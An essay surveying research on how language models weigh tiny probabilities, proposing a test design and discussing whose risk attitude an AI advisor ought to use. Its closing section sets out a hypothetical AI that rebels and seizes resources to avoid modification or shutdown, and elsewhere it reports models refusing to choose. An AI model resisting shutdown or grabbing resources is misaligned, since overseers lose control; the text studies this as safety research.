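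An advisor can often avoid naming a probability by working out how high it would have to be to change the decision. For an expected value maximizer, the foundation's long shot beats the safe bet only if its chance of success is above 2 in 10 billion. The advisor can ask whether any record, experiment or well-tested theory shows that the chance is higher. If nothing does, the advisor should say that expected value can't settle the choice, instead of making up a figure.

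Declining to calculate doesn't settle the choice either, because an advisor that ignored every ungrounded probability would ignore any danger posed by a technology too new to have a track record. In such cases, the advisor could recommend paying for better evidence first. If a $50,000 study could show whether the probability is nearer 1 in a million or 1 in a trillion, the foundation would be wise to commission it before giving up 2,000 lives.

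## How current language models handle tiny probabilities

An advisor that accepts a stated probability still has to decide how much weight to give it. Developers don't write a rule for this into a language model. The model's choices between gambles are a by-product of training, so the only way to learn which rule they resemble, if any, is to test them. Researchers have run many such tests, but mostly with probabilities that are clearly not tiny.

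### Bids for the St. Petersburg game

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing how models handle tiny probabilities, in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*. They described the St. Petersburg game to 28 models, asked each for the most it would pay to play, and told it to answer with only a number. The models were bidding hypothetical dollars for themselves, not advising someone else.

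They ran each prompt 10 times at temperature 0, where a model nearly always gives its most likely answer, and 30 times at 0.7, where its answers vary more. They used each model's median bid. For most models, they turned off reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering. The newest models were from April 2026.

Someone who maximizes expected money would pay any price to play this game. At temperature 0, 25 of the 28 models named a finite sum, with a median bid of $20. At temperature 0.7, 26 did, with a median of $10. People also tend to offer small sums, so the models looked about as cautious as people.

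Huang and colleagues then capped the game at 20 tosses, with a prize of $2²⁰ (about $1 million) if all twenty land tails. Each toss adds $1 of expected value and the prize for twenty tails adds another $1, so the shortened game is worth $21. Most models bid that amount. At temperature 0, 25 of the 28 models fell into the category for bids of exactly $21, which also includes infinite bids, and at temperature 0.7, 26 did.

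A bid of $21 gives very small chances their full weight. The top prize comes up about once in 524,000 games and accounts for $2 of the $21. A model that ignored chances below Buffon's 1 in 10,000 would have bid about $13, and one that applied Cramér's square root to the prizes would have bid about $6. The low bids for the full game therefore can't come from consistently underweighting small probabilities.

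### Paying more for a worse game

If any of the first twenty tosses lands heads, the full game and the shortened game pay the same. If all twenty land tails, the shortened game pays $2²⁰ and the full game pays at least twice that. The full game therefore stochastically dominates the shortened one, so nobody who prefers more money to less should bid more for the shortened game.

Huang and colleagues don't print each model's bids, but their totals show that many models offered more for the shortened game than for the full game, even though the full game is better. At temperature 0, a median of $20 means that at least 13 models offered $20 or less for the full game. Only three of the 28 fell outside the category for $21 bids on the shortened game. At least ten models must therefore have offered $20 or less for the full game and $21 or more for the shortened one. The same reasoning gives at least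 eleven models at temperature 0.7.

None of the four rules recommends this pattern. The most likely explanation is that the models calculate when the expected value is finite and fall back on a familiar answer when it isn't. The St. Petersburg game is famous, and many writers have said that sensible people would pay little to play it. The experiment recorded only the models' answers, so it can't confirm this explanation.

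If the explanation is right, the models' caution is less likely to carry over to advice. The foundation's long shot has a finite expected value of 10,000 lives, so it is more like the shortened game than the full one.

### Wealth, occupation and repeated play

In another version, the prompt gave the model's wealth as either $100 or $10,000. At both temperatures, 13 of the 28 models were classified as staking everything. Someone who bids $100 has a 1 in 64 chance of winning the money back, and someone who bids $10,000 has a 1 in 8,192 chance. At most three of these models had made infinite bids when the prompt didn't mention wealth, so at least ten switched from a finite bid to staking all they had. Only five models bid moderately more when richer, as people tend to.

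Another prompt gave each model $10,000 to play 100 games at one fixed price, so it could pay at most $100 a game. At temperature 0, 15 models bid the full $100, and at 0.7, 13 did. A player who bids that much has less than a 2 percent chance of getting the $10,000 back. Even the 1 in 8,192 chance of recovering a $10,000 bid, though, is more than 100,000 times the foundation's 1 in 10⁹.

The models made much less use of a job title. Huang and colleagues told each model that it was an agricultural sorter, a registered nurse or a computer systems manager in Washington, jobs with average pay of about $37,000, $119,000 and $235,000. Bids rose steadily with pay in only four models at temperature 0 and six at 0.7. The rest gave the same bid for each job or changed it in no consistent direction. In real conversations, clients are more likely to mention their job than their bank balance, so an advisor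 that can't use that information will give some of them poor financial advice.

The models followed expected value more closely when they were asked to calculate it first. At temperature 0, the number of models that bid the full $100 per game rose from 15 to 22, and the number that staked all their wealth rose from 13 to 18. An advisor asked to compare two grants will usually calculate expected value even if the user doesn't request it.

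Asking the model to imagine that it was human had a limited effect. At temperature 0, 73 of 112 response patterns stayed in the same non-human category, and the bid fell in only 32 of 140 comparisons.

Huang and colleagues also compared three Qwen models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. At temperature 0, the tuned models bid less in 25 of 48 comparisons. Response patterns at a mathematical limit, such as $21 or the full $100, fell from 17 to 8 out of 42. But those resembling human behaviour rose only from 2 to 5, and at temperature 0.7 they fell from 3 to 1. In this one family of models, instruction tuning often lowered bids but did not produce a consistent attitude to risk.

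### Enormous payoffs at ordinary odds

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tested far larger stakes. Its benchmark, RiskAverseOOD, gives a model imaginary money of its own and a choice of gambles. One option offers a good chance of a modest payoff, and another a lower chance of a much larger one. The modest option counts as safe if an agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) and a B of $100 would choose it. Before any training on such choices, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, took the safe option in only about 2 percent of the astronomical-stakes situations.

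A gamble with an astronomical payoff can still have ordinary odds. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses the same benchmark and prints examples from three of its other sets, in which the probabilities run from 1 to 99 percent. In one example, a model with $70,000 chooses between an 86 percent chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78 percent chance of gaining $890,000, and loses everything if its gamble fails. The benchmark counts the $28,000 option as the safe one, though most people would surely choose the other. If the astronomical gambles have similar odds, the 2 percent figure is evidence about how models handle enormous payoffs, but hardly any evidence about how they handle tiny probabilities.

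This result is limited evidence even about payoffs. When one prize is 10⁵⁰ times larger than another, a model that values prizes by their square root still treats the larger one as 10²⁵ times better. At any ordinary odds it would choose that prize, as would an expected value maximizer or a model that ignores every chance below 1 in 10,000. The result suggests that Qwen3-8B has no low ceiling on the value of money, but doesn't show which of the other rules the model resembles.

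Dhoot and colleagues ran newer open models on the first 200 situations in each set. The table shows how often each model took the safe option before any training in risk aversion.

| Model | Medium stakes | High stakes | Astronomical stakes | Lives saved | A user's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.0% | 47.5% | 40.5% | 39.3% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 29.5% | 20.9% | 5.6% | 28.4% | 32.4% |
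| Gemma-4-12B | 18.0% | 7.0% | 4.0% | 16.0% | 23.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 25.0% | 14.0% | 2.5% | 14.7% | 21.3% |

Three of the four models took the safe option less often as the stakes rose. Qwen3.5-9B stayed between 40 and 48 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from choosing between two options at random, so its figures may not reflect caution.

The last two columns each mix low, medium, high and astronomical stakes, so they can be compared with each other but not with the first three. Each model took the safe option slightly less often when lives were at stake than when a user's money was. That is defensible, since risk aversion makes more sense for money than for lives.

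How a model describes itself is a poor guide to these choices. Dhoot and colleagues asked the models whether they would make various statements about risk. Gemma-4-31B's answers matched risk-averse, risk-neutral and risk-seeking characters 51 percent of the time each. A model that always answered "yes" would score 50 percent on each. Yet Gemma-4-31B took the riskier option in 97.5 percent of the astronomical gambles, and when it had to divide a budget between a gamble and a safe use, its median answer was to gamble all of it.

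### What even odds can and cannot reveal

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, tested more capable models, but only on gambles with even odds. Each model chose between a sure amount and a 50 percent chance of 20 tokens, an imaginary currency. They varied the sure amount to find where each model switched between the two. Because the amounts rose in whole-token steps, the researchers counted a switch at about 9.5 tokens as risk-neutral.

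The recipient of the tokens also varied. When the recipient was a person, the model had to estimate what that person would prefer, so this experiment is the closest of these to giving advice. GPT-5.6 Sol switched at 9.5 tokens whether it was choosing for itself, for another AI or for a person. Claude Opus 5 switched at 9.1 for itself and 8.0 for a person, and Kimi K3 at 9.6 and 7.8. Five of the nine models treated recipients differently, and all five were at least as cautious for a person as for any other recipient.

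Newer models came closer to expected value. Among OpenAI's full-size models, the switching point rose from 7.6 tokens in GPT-4.1 to 9.5 in GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are simply more likely to calculate the expected value. Older models were also closer to risk-neutral when they saw all the sure amounts together or wrote out their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier. This fits the results from the shortened St. Petersburg game.

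There were exceptions. Opus 5's switching point moved by up to 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together or in separate prompts, while GPT-5.6 Sol's stayed the same. Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, often refused to choose. Some models also kept choosing the safe option in realistic stories where a bad result had a definite consequence, such as a bridge closure or a bank seizure.

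Larger sums also made the leading models more cautious. In gambles worth $10 on average, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5 percent of the expected value to avoid the risk. At $10 million, they would give up about 15 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol's figure rose from zero to about 8 percent. The open models in Dhoot and colleagues' tests seem to have become less cautious as the sums grew, but those tests used a different kind of gamble. Mikaelson and colleagues scaled both payoffs up in proportion, while RiskAverseOOD sets a modest payoff against a far larger one.

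Tests of this kind commonly use moderate odds. For example, an item in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) offers a choice between a certain $100 and a 50 percent chance of $220. Such items can show whether a model is cautious about ordinary bets, but they provide almost no evidence of how it would treat a 1 in 10⁹ chance.

Opus 5's switch at 8 tokens illustrates the problem. A version of Buchak's rule with r(p) = p^1.33 values the gamble at 8.0 tokens. So, roughly, does a formula that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman fitted to people's choices in 1992, which gives a chance p of a gain the weight

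w(p) = p^0.61 / [p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61]^(1/0.61).

If value rises in proportion to tokens, this formula puts the gamble at 8.4. But the two rules give very different values for the foundation's long shot. It is worth about 11 lives under Buchak's rule, which underweights small probabilities, and about 32 million under Tversky and Kahneman's formula, which overweights them. An advisor that followed their formula would choose the long shot over saving 30 million people, which even an expected value maximizer would refuse to do.

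### Whether models inflate small chances

Tversky and Kahneman's formula is part of prospect theory, according to which people give too much weight to small probabilities of a gain and too little to moderate ones. The theory helps explain why the same person might buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Language models learn from what people write, so they could have acquired the same tendency.

Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, gave five models choices in a range of realistic scenarios and then the same basic decision as bare mathematics. Payne wrote new scenarios so that they would not be in the models' training data. Payne hypothesised that language carries human judgement, and that models acquired people's biases along with their language. If so, how much risk a model accepts could depend on how the client describes the gamble. But the experiment tested the effect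 of framing, such as whether a choice appears as a gain or a loss, and did not test how models weigh one-in-a-billion chances.

*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) fits prospect theory to models' choices, including a parameter for how much they distort probabilities, and finds that their decision-making is unstable under uncertainty. Extending even a stable estimate to tiny chances would be risky. Changing the distortion parameter in Tversky and Kahneman's formula from 0.61 to 0.7 lowers the long shot's value from 32 million lives to 5 million.

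How models behave when they reason before answering is also an open question. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik compared 20 models with human subjects, sometimes stating the odds and sometimes leaving the model to infer them from experience. They report that reasoning models behaved differently from conversational ones, so Huang and colleagues might have gotten different St. Petersburg results if they had left reasoning on. Inferring the odds from experience would not work for the foundation's long shot, because it would take a record of billions of outcomes to distinguish 1 in 10⁹ from zero.

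A model can also weigh a chance correctly and then describe it badly. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models tend to attach higher probabilities than people do to the same hedging words, so a client who reads "unlikely" may infer a lower probability than the model estimated. An advisor should therefore give the number, especially for tiny chances, where "extremely unlikely" could mean 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10⁹.

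### A direct test

None of these experiments tests how a model advises someone about a tiny chance of saving an enormous number of people. Mikaelson and colleagues say that very low probabilities of extreme payoffs or harms need further study. A direct test could use the foundation case almost unchanged.

In the main part of the test, the tester would lower the long shot's probability while keeping its expected value at 10,000 lives. The prize would be 20,000 lives at a 50 percent chance, 10¹⁰ at one in a million, and 10¹³ at one in a billion. At each probability, the tester would vary the number of lives in the safe bet to find where the model switches between the two bets. The table shows where it would switch under five rules.

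| Rule | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10⁶ | 1 in 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Bounded utility (CARA, B = 10⁶) | 9,950 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Tail discounting (0.01%) | 10,000 | 9,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Buchak's rule, r(p) = p² | 5,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Tversky and Kahneman's weights | 8,400 | 145,000 | 2.2 million | 32 million |

At even odds, three of the rules give answers within 50 lives of one another. At 1 in 1,000, the rules' answers are already far apart, except those of expected value and tail discounting, which diverge by the time the probability falls to 1 in 10⁶. Much of the useful evidence would therefore come from probabilities that are small but not absurdly so, where a model has less reason to treat the question as a philosophical puzzle.

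Tests that hold expected value fixed can't establish whether a model is a fanatic, so a second series should fix the probability at 1 in 10⁹ and keep raising the prize. A model that squares the probability would eventually switch to the long shot, while a model with a low ceiling on value or a high probability cutoff never would.

The tester should also use all three versions of the foundation case, because the three answers together identify a rule better than any one answer does.

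| Small chance | Small shift | Small danger | Rule with this pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | Long shot | Pay | Expected value |
| Safe bet | Safe bet | Pay | CARA with B = 10⁶ |
| Safe bet | Long shot | Pay | Buchak's rule, r(p) = p² |
| Safe bet | Long shot | Do not pay | Tail discounting |
| Safe bet | Safe bet | Do not pay | Quantile discounting, or utility with both a ceiling and a floor |

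The tester could separate the two rules in the last row by making the ten trillion people almost certain to survive in the small-shift version. A model whose utility has a ceiling would then start to favour the shift, but a quantile discounter wouldn't. Many models will probably match no row, and the St. Petersburg results suggest that some will give contradictory answers. Including a few pairs in which one option dominates the other, with both options in the same prompt, would test whether models still make the mistake when they can compare the options.

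Half the prompts should put the model in charge of the money, and in the other half a trustee should ask it for a recommendation. Models that are more cautious for a person than for themselves may also be more cautious as advisors, but Mikaelson and colleagues' results suggest that this will vary from model to model. In the advice prompts, the tester should record whether the model mentions that the long shot will almost certainly save nobody, and whether it asks what the trustees think about risk. Refusals to choose should be counted separately from choices of the safe bet.

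The tester should also vary the source of the probability. In one condition, independent reviewers could derive the 1 in 10⁹ from test data. In the other, an applicant could give the same figure without evidence and add zeros to the payoff each time the model refuses. A model that rejects the applicant's proposal but accepts the one backed by reviewers is responding to the evidence, though it may still be fanatical. If it accepts both, anyone can steer its advice by claiming a larger payoff. The tester should repeat the comparison at even odds to check that a model that rejects the applicant isn't just reacting to a suspicious tone.

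The main series has 792 prompts, one for each combination of three versions of the case, two roles, two sources, six probabilities and eleven sizes of safe bet. Ten answers to each prompt would give 7,920 answers per model. The tester should run the whole set once with reasoning on and once with it off, and reword the story often enough that no model can recognize it as Pascal's mugging.

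## Whose attitude to risk an AI advisor should use

A test like this could show how a model treats long shots, but not how it should treat them when advising somebody else. The foundation's advisor could copy the trustees' attitude to risk, apply one its developer chose, or explain what several rules recommend and leave the choice to the trustees. Buchak and Tarsney both think reasonable people can differ in their attitudes to risk, so someone has to decide whose attitude the advisor should use. If only one attitude were rational, the advisor could apply that one.

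### Proxies and ready-made tools

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán 2024) starts with two diners who have the same tastes but, like Buchak's Alice and Bob, different reasons for their choices. One simply wants a guaranteed table. An AI assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds would send both to the same restaurant, which would be wrong for one of them.

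An AI assistant could be designed as a proxy, which represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk. It could also be designed as a ready-made tool, which aims at good results for the user but whose developer fixes or limits its attitude to risk. Users may still be able to choose among several such tools, as employees choose among conservative, moderate and aggressive pension portfolios.

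The choice between these designs depends partly on why attitudes to risk matter. Suppose a cautious client learns that a financial advisor made an extremely risky bet with their retirement savings. The bet paid off, leaving the client with slightly more money than a safe investment would have. If caution is only a strategy for getting money, the client has lost nothing, which favours tools. But if the client cares about not having their savings put at risk, the advisor has deprived them of something, which favours proxies.

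A proxy makes most sense when an AI writes emails or negotiates in someone's name, because other people will treat its choices as that person's own. An advisor instead speaks to the trustees, who can listen to a view that differs from theirs and reject it. They would learn less from an advisor that shared all their attitudes.

Clatterbuck and colleagues lean towards tools, whose attitude to risk is set by the developer, because some users are reckless and developers share responsibility for what their systems do. Intermediate designs are also possible, such as a proxy that copies the user's attitude unless it is unreasonable, or a default that users can partly adjust.

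Mikaelson and colleagues propose risk profiles to help people choose a model. A profile would record how cautious the model is on average, how much its caution varies with the subject, and how sharply it switches between safe and risky options. Models already differ in these ways, so anyone who picks a model for advice also picks an attitude to risk, probably without knowing it.

### Measuring a client's attitude

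A proxy has to find out its user's attitude to risk. Economists often ask people to choose between hypothetical lotteries, but Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against relying on the answers. In a 2002 experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, people were more cautious with real money than with imagined payoffs. Which of two people appears more cautious can even depend on the method used.

Real behaviour is a more valid guide to a person's attitude to risk than general self-reports, but self-reports are more reliable. A survey of about 22,000 Germans found that asking people how willing they were to take risks gave a fairly good estimate of their overall attitude. A single trait explained about 60 percent of the variation in their attitudes across areas such as health, driving and money.

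Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest asking users to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and sorting them into five classes. A travel assistant might send someone who answers 0 or 1 to the airport six hours before an international flight, someone who answers 4 to 6 three hours before, and someone who answers 9 or 10 one hour before. An assistant that uses broad classes is less likely to mistake noise for a preference than one that uses precise estimates. The assistant could then adjust to the user's behavior in one area, without assuming that someone who risks missing a flight also wants risky medical treatment.

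*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) also found that people's choices were a better guide than their descriptions. Ellis and Huang analysed 267 people who each made 13 choices between lotteries and wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them. Both affected how much the participants could earn. An AI that saw only the choices predicted 74 percent of a person's later choices, and one that saw only the instructions predicted 71 percent. Choices in just two well-chosen lotteries predicted as well as the instructions did. But an AI that knew nothing about the person predicted 65 percent, so either kind of information helped only modestly. Participants were also poor judges of which AI would serve them better. When the two differed in accuracy, 56 percent chose the more accurate one, which was not significantly more than chance.

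None of these methods reveals much about attitudes to tiny probabilities. Trustees, like AI models, can give similar answers at ordinary odds and still disagree about a one-in-a-billion chance. No foundation has a track record with such chances, so the advisor would have to ask the trustees about them directly, and hypothetical choices of this kind are the least reliable.

Close matching also requires personal information. *Position* (2025), a paper on overcautious health advice, objects to giving AI providers details of people's mental health, criminal history and finances. A 0-to-10 question avoids most of that problem, which is another reason to use broad classes.

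### The moral proxy problem

Even a perfect measurement of every client's attitude to risk wouldn't settle whether an AI advisor should use those attitudes. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma asks on whose behalf an artificial agent acts if it isn't morally responsible for its own choices. She calls this the moral proxy problem. The agent could act for the user, who would otherwise have made one choice, or for a designer or regulator, who settles many such choices at once.

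In one of her examples, a rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50 percent chance of saving three. Many people would choose the first, and it is hard to call them irrational or immoral. But suppose a designer has to program the same choice for a hundred independent cases like this. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always choosing the gamble saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5 percent chance of saving fewer than 100. Insisting on certainty looks unreasonable from the designer's position.

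The same thing happens with small risks of harm. A self-driving car can either stay in its lane, with a 0.3 percent chance of killing one pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1 percent chance of killing two people in another car. A cautious driver might stay in lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 such decisions, staying in lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200.

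Neither the designer nor the users are inconsistent, because they face different choices. Thoma sees serious drawbacks in siding with either. If the designer's view prevails, companies or governments impose one attitude to risk where reasonable people disagree, and users live with decisions they would not have made. If the users' view prevails, the designer knowingly adopts a policy that will almost certainly lead to more deaths. Sharing responsibility doesn't solve the problem, because the machine still needs one policy.

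The case for adopting the user's attitude to risk is stronger when an AI only gives advice, because the user still decides. But if most users follow the advice, the developer is in nearly the same position as the designer of the car.

Thoma's argument for the designer's view depends on being nearly certain of the total, which is much harder with long shots. Suppose each foundation can save 2,000 people for certain or take an independent gamble that saves 10,000 on average. The table shows how many foundations must take the gamble to have a 99 percent chance of together saving more people than the safe bets would.

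| Chance that each gamble succeeds | Lives saved if it does | Smallest number of foundations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 20,000 | 7 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 million | 459 |
| 1 in a million | 10 billion | 4.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | 10 trillion | 4.6 billion |

A developer with a few hundred foundations as clients has a good reason to steer them towards gambles with ordinary odds. But no developer will ever advise 4.6 billion foundations, so considering all its clients together gives a developer almost no reason to recommend the one-in-a-billion long shot.

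### When other people bear the risk

In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), Thoma distinguishes three views about choosing for someone else. One allows any reasonable attitude to risk, another requires a particular attitude, and the third requires deferring to the person affected. Suppose a patient must either lose two years of life for certain or accept a 10 percent chance of losing eighteen. A risk-neutral chooser would slightly favour the gamble, but a relative who knows the patient hates gambling has good reason to choose the certain loss.

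In strategic advice, the user often doesn't bear the risk. If the long shot fails, 2,000 people will die, but the trustees will be fine. An advisor that copies the trustees' attitude to risk is therefore deferring to the wrong people. Letting a minister's personal taste for risk decide a country's flood defences would be just as odd.

Deferring to the people affected has problems too. Most of the ten trillion people don't exist yet and can't be asked. Even known attitudes can conflict with the overall good. Suppose a government must choose between two health programmes for a million people. One gives everybody ten more years of life, and the other gives thirty more years to half of them, chosen at random. If everyone weights a gain by the square of its probability, each person values the second programme at 7.5 years and prefers the first. Yet the second is sure to add 15 million years of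 life in total, compared with 10 million for the first. The second programme is open to the objection that it leaves people unequal, but Thoma notes that similar conflicts arise even where the standard objections don't apply.

Governments already have a partial convention for choosing an attitude to risk. Health economists often measure the value of a year in a given state of health without mentioning risk, then recommend whatever maximizes the expected total. This method is risk-neutral, whatever patients' own attitudes to risk. Thoma also mentions Tobey Scharding's proposal that a public risk is justified if it is acceptable to someone with the population's average attitude. An advisor to a government could report the results of both methods, since neither depends on the minister's own attitude.

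A company's attitude to risk can be misleading because the company doesn't bear all of its losses. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose losses stop once their budget runs out. One of its numerical examples applies equally well to a company with $10 million.

| Plan | Gain | Loss | True expected value | Expected value to the company |
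|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 90% chance of $10m | 10% chance of $20m | $7m | $8m |
| Extreme | 95% chance of $10m | 5% chance of $100m | $4.5m | $9m |

The company prefers the extreme plan because it can lose only $10 million, while its creditors or neighbours bear the other $90 million. A proxy would recommend that plan even though it is worse overall.

When nobody knows the affected person's attitude to risk, Buchak would assume the most cautious reasonable one. She compares this to driving a carpool, where you would need everyone's permission to drive with broken seatbelts, but not to arrive late because you were fixing them. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that people can also complain about losing a chance of something better. Treating that complaint as less serious already assumes a good deal of risk aversion.

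Caution on behalf of others is also ambiguous when their interests conflict. In the small-danger version, the cautious choice for the 2,000 is to keep their health programme open, but for the ten trillion it is to remove the danger. In a talk, Buchak (2026) argued that taking risks for another person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens among people. The foundation's choice is a clear example, because no attitude to risk can by itself settle whose claim is stronger.

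### Staking everything, or ignoring a catastrophe

Clatterbuck and colleagues ask whether a developer could responsibly offer an investment assistant that puts a client's entire savings into lottery tickets. They note that a human financial advisor can't stop a client from putting everything into cryptocurrency, but doesn't have to help. An AI advisor should at least tell a client who wants the tickets that they will almost certainly lose their savings, and describe how they would live afterwards. It could also point out that spending only a tenth of the savings on tickets would give them a tenth of the chance of winning and leave them the other nine tenths. A client who understands this and is risking only their own money is entitled to decide. Trustees who want to stake a whole endowment have a weaker claim to make that choice, because donors gave the money for a purpose and other people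 depend on it.

Telling clients such things may lose the developer some goodwill. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) warns that an assistant optimized for engagement may approve judgements it should question. The paper argues that developers have a duty of loyalty not to put their own interest in engagement ahead of the user's interests. An advisor that encourages a desperate gamble because the client enjoys the encouragement does not meet that standard, even if it closely matches the client's attitude to risk.

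Suppose a chemical company wants to drop a safety system, which would raise the yearly chance of a leak that kills 20,000 people by 1 in 100,000. The company asks its AI advisor to leave such a remote possibility out of the plan. Someone who skips flood insurance on their own house takes a similar attitude to risk, but they bear the loss themselves. The company would keep the savings while its neighbours bore the loss. If 500 plants ran without the system for thirty years, the added risk would create a 14 percent chance of at least one such leak.

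The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The company's plan doesn't meet this condition, so the company's willingness to take the risk doesn't make it acceptable. The advisor should keep the danger listed in the plan and explain the evidence for the 1 in 100,000 estimate. It should hold dangers to the same standard of evidence as promised gains, but it doesn't have to add every disaster it can imagine. Once the advisor has named the danger, the company can't claim that it didn't know, so going ahead without adequate precautions would be reckless rather than merely negligent, in the terms Clatterbuck and colleagues use.

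### Telling the client what the advice depends on

Whichever attitude an advisor uses, it can disclose when a recommendation depends on a tiny probability. It could tell the trustees that the long shot has five times the expected value of the safe bet, that this advantage comes entirely from a 1 in 10⁹ chance, and that the long shot will almost certainly save nobody. It could add that the safe bet is better under a rule that puts a low ceiling on utility or one that ignores very small chances. The trustees could then make a choice they would not have known about from the recommendation alone.

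Disclosure has to come before the choice. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that after a bad result, an AI could tell its user that there was a 20 percent chance of it happening, and ask whether they still want it to make such decisions. That works for risks that come up often enough to learn from. But if an advisor recommends one-in-a-billion projects, they will almost certainly all fail whether its estimates are right or a thousand times too high, so the user can't learn from the results.

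Developers might also use disclosure to shift blame to users. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss an Uber test car that alerted its safety driver 0.2 seconds before hitting and killing a pedestrian in 2018. They conclude that a user's approval counts only if the user has had enough time and information to judge. A line about tiny probabilities at the end of a forty-page grant report wouldn't meet that standard.

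A more serious worry is that, even with disclosure, the advisor still makes the decision through its choice of wording. In the small-shift version, an advisor can accurately say that the grant raises the chance of saving ten trillion people from 50 percent to 50.0000001 percent, which sounds pointless, or that it saves 10,000 people in expectation, which sounds excellent. Listing the rules raises the same problem. Three cautious rules and one bold one make caution look like the majority view, though the developer chose which rules to include.

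Reasons can influence clients as much as numbers do. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants preferred an AI advisor that argued from the participants' own values, even when it didn't recommend the option those values favoured. This is encouraging for an advisor that has to disagree with its client. It also means an advisor could lead trustees to either grant by describing that grant in terms of what they care about.

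Developers can measure how much the wording affects boards' choices by assigning it at random. If 80 percent of boards choose the safe bet after reading one accurate description and 30 percent choose it after reading another, the wording changes the choice for at least half of them. In that case, the advisor should give both descriptions and ask the trustees to explain their choice in their own words. The developer should also publish the standard wording so that people outside the company can check whether it favours one side.

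## Training a model's attitude to risk

Once a developer has decided how its models should treat long shots, it has to train them to act that way. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a description of how they want their models to behave, and use it in training.

### What developers ask for

When Anthropic released a new version of its constitution for Claude in January 2026, it said that the content directly shapes how its Claude models behave, though their answers might not always match it. An analysis on the legal website Lawfare says Anthropic had to choose between giving Claude "clear rules and decision procedures" and cultivating good judgement. Anthropic chose judgement and kept only seven absolute prohibitions, on such things as helping to make weapons of mass destruction or undermining oversight of AI.

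Maximizing expected value and ignoring every chance below 1 in 10,000 are both decision procedures. A developer that relies on the model's judgement instead leaves it to work out from its whole training how much a one-in-a-billion chance should count. This may suit questions where the evidence behind a probability matters more than the number, but it makes the advice hard to predict.

Absolute prohibitions seem to offer some protection against being swayed by a tiny chance of a huge benefit, because no promised benefit is large enough to justify an exception. But small probabilities also make the prohibitions hard to apply, since almost any answer about chemistry has a minute chance of helping someone build a weapon. A model that refused whenever the chance was above zero couldn't teach chemistry, so a model needs some way to judge which chances are small enough to accept.

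OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Root rules, which neither developers nor users can override, mostly forbid things, including behaviour that could contribute to a catastrophe. Under the October 2025 version, a model was supposed to default to inaction if two root rules conflicted, and to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a file. These defaults are sensible for an agent with access to somebody's computer, but they would help little in the foundation's small-danger version. Doing nothing there keeps the health programme open but leaves ten trillion people exposed, and deaths from either choice are irreversible.

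The same version told models not to let a user's commands or moral arguments change how they interpret higher-ranking rules. That should stop a mugger who wants the model to break a rule. But a user can still claim that a speculative charity would save ten trillion lives and ask the model to recommend it, which doesn't require breaking a rule.

OpenAI has since replaced this version. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced guidance organized around five values. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, facilitating human agency, and acting with care, and observes that they often conflict. They could easily conflict if trustees wanted to stake an endowment on an unlikely payoff.

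Two of the passages that Mowshowitz quotes are relevant to advice about risk. Under one, the model should consider how a user might respond to learning of consequences they had overlooked, or to having a chance to reconsider. The model may raise such points, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. So it could tell the trustees that the long shot will almost certainly save nobody, but it shouldn't leave the long shot out of its report because it predicts that they will eventually choose the safe bet.

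The other passage requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a test or simulation. Without such a rule, a model that assigned a 99 percent probability to being in a test could give every danger only a hundredth of its usual weight.

Mowshowitz mainly objects that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so a model learns little from them about hard cases. The foundation's choice is a hard case, since people who agree on all five values could still disagree about which grant to make.

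### Caution about an AI's own resources

In June 2026, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill proposed a much more specific target in *Risk-Averse AIs*. They want developers to train AIs to be risk-averse about resources that the AIs themselves control, such as money and computing power. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100.

The proposal is meant as a safeguard in case an AI develops goals nobody intended. Suppose an AI cares only about making paperclips and thinks it has a 50 percent chance of seizing all the resources in the universe. If it starts making paperclips openly, its developers will modify it or shut it down, so it has little to lose by rebelling. They could give it something to lose by paying it for its work and letting it spend the money on whatever it likes, subject to some vetting. But if it is risk-neutral, it will want more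 than half the universe's resources to refrain from rebelling, and it may not believe anyone who offers that much.

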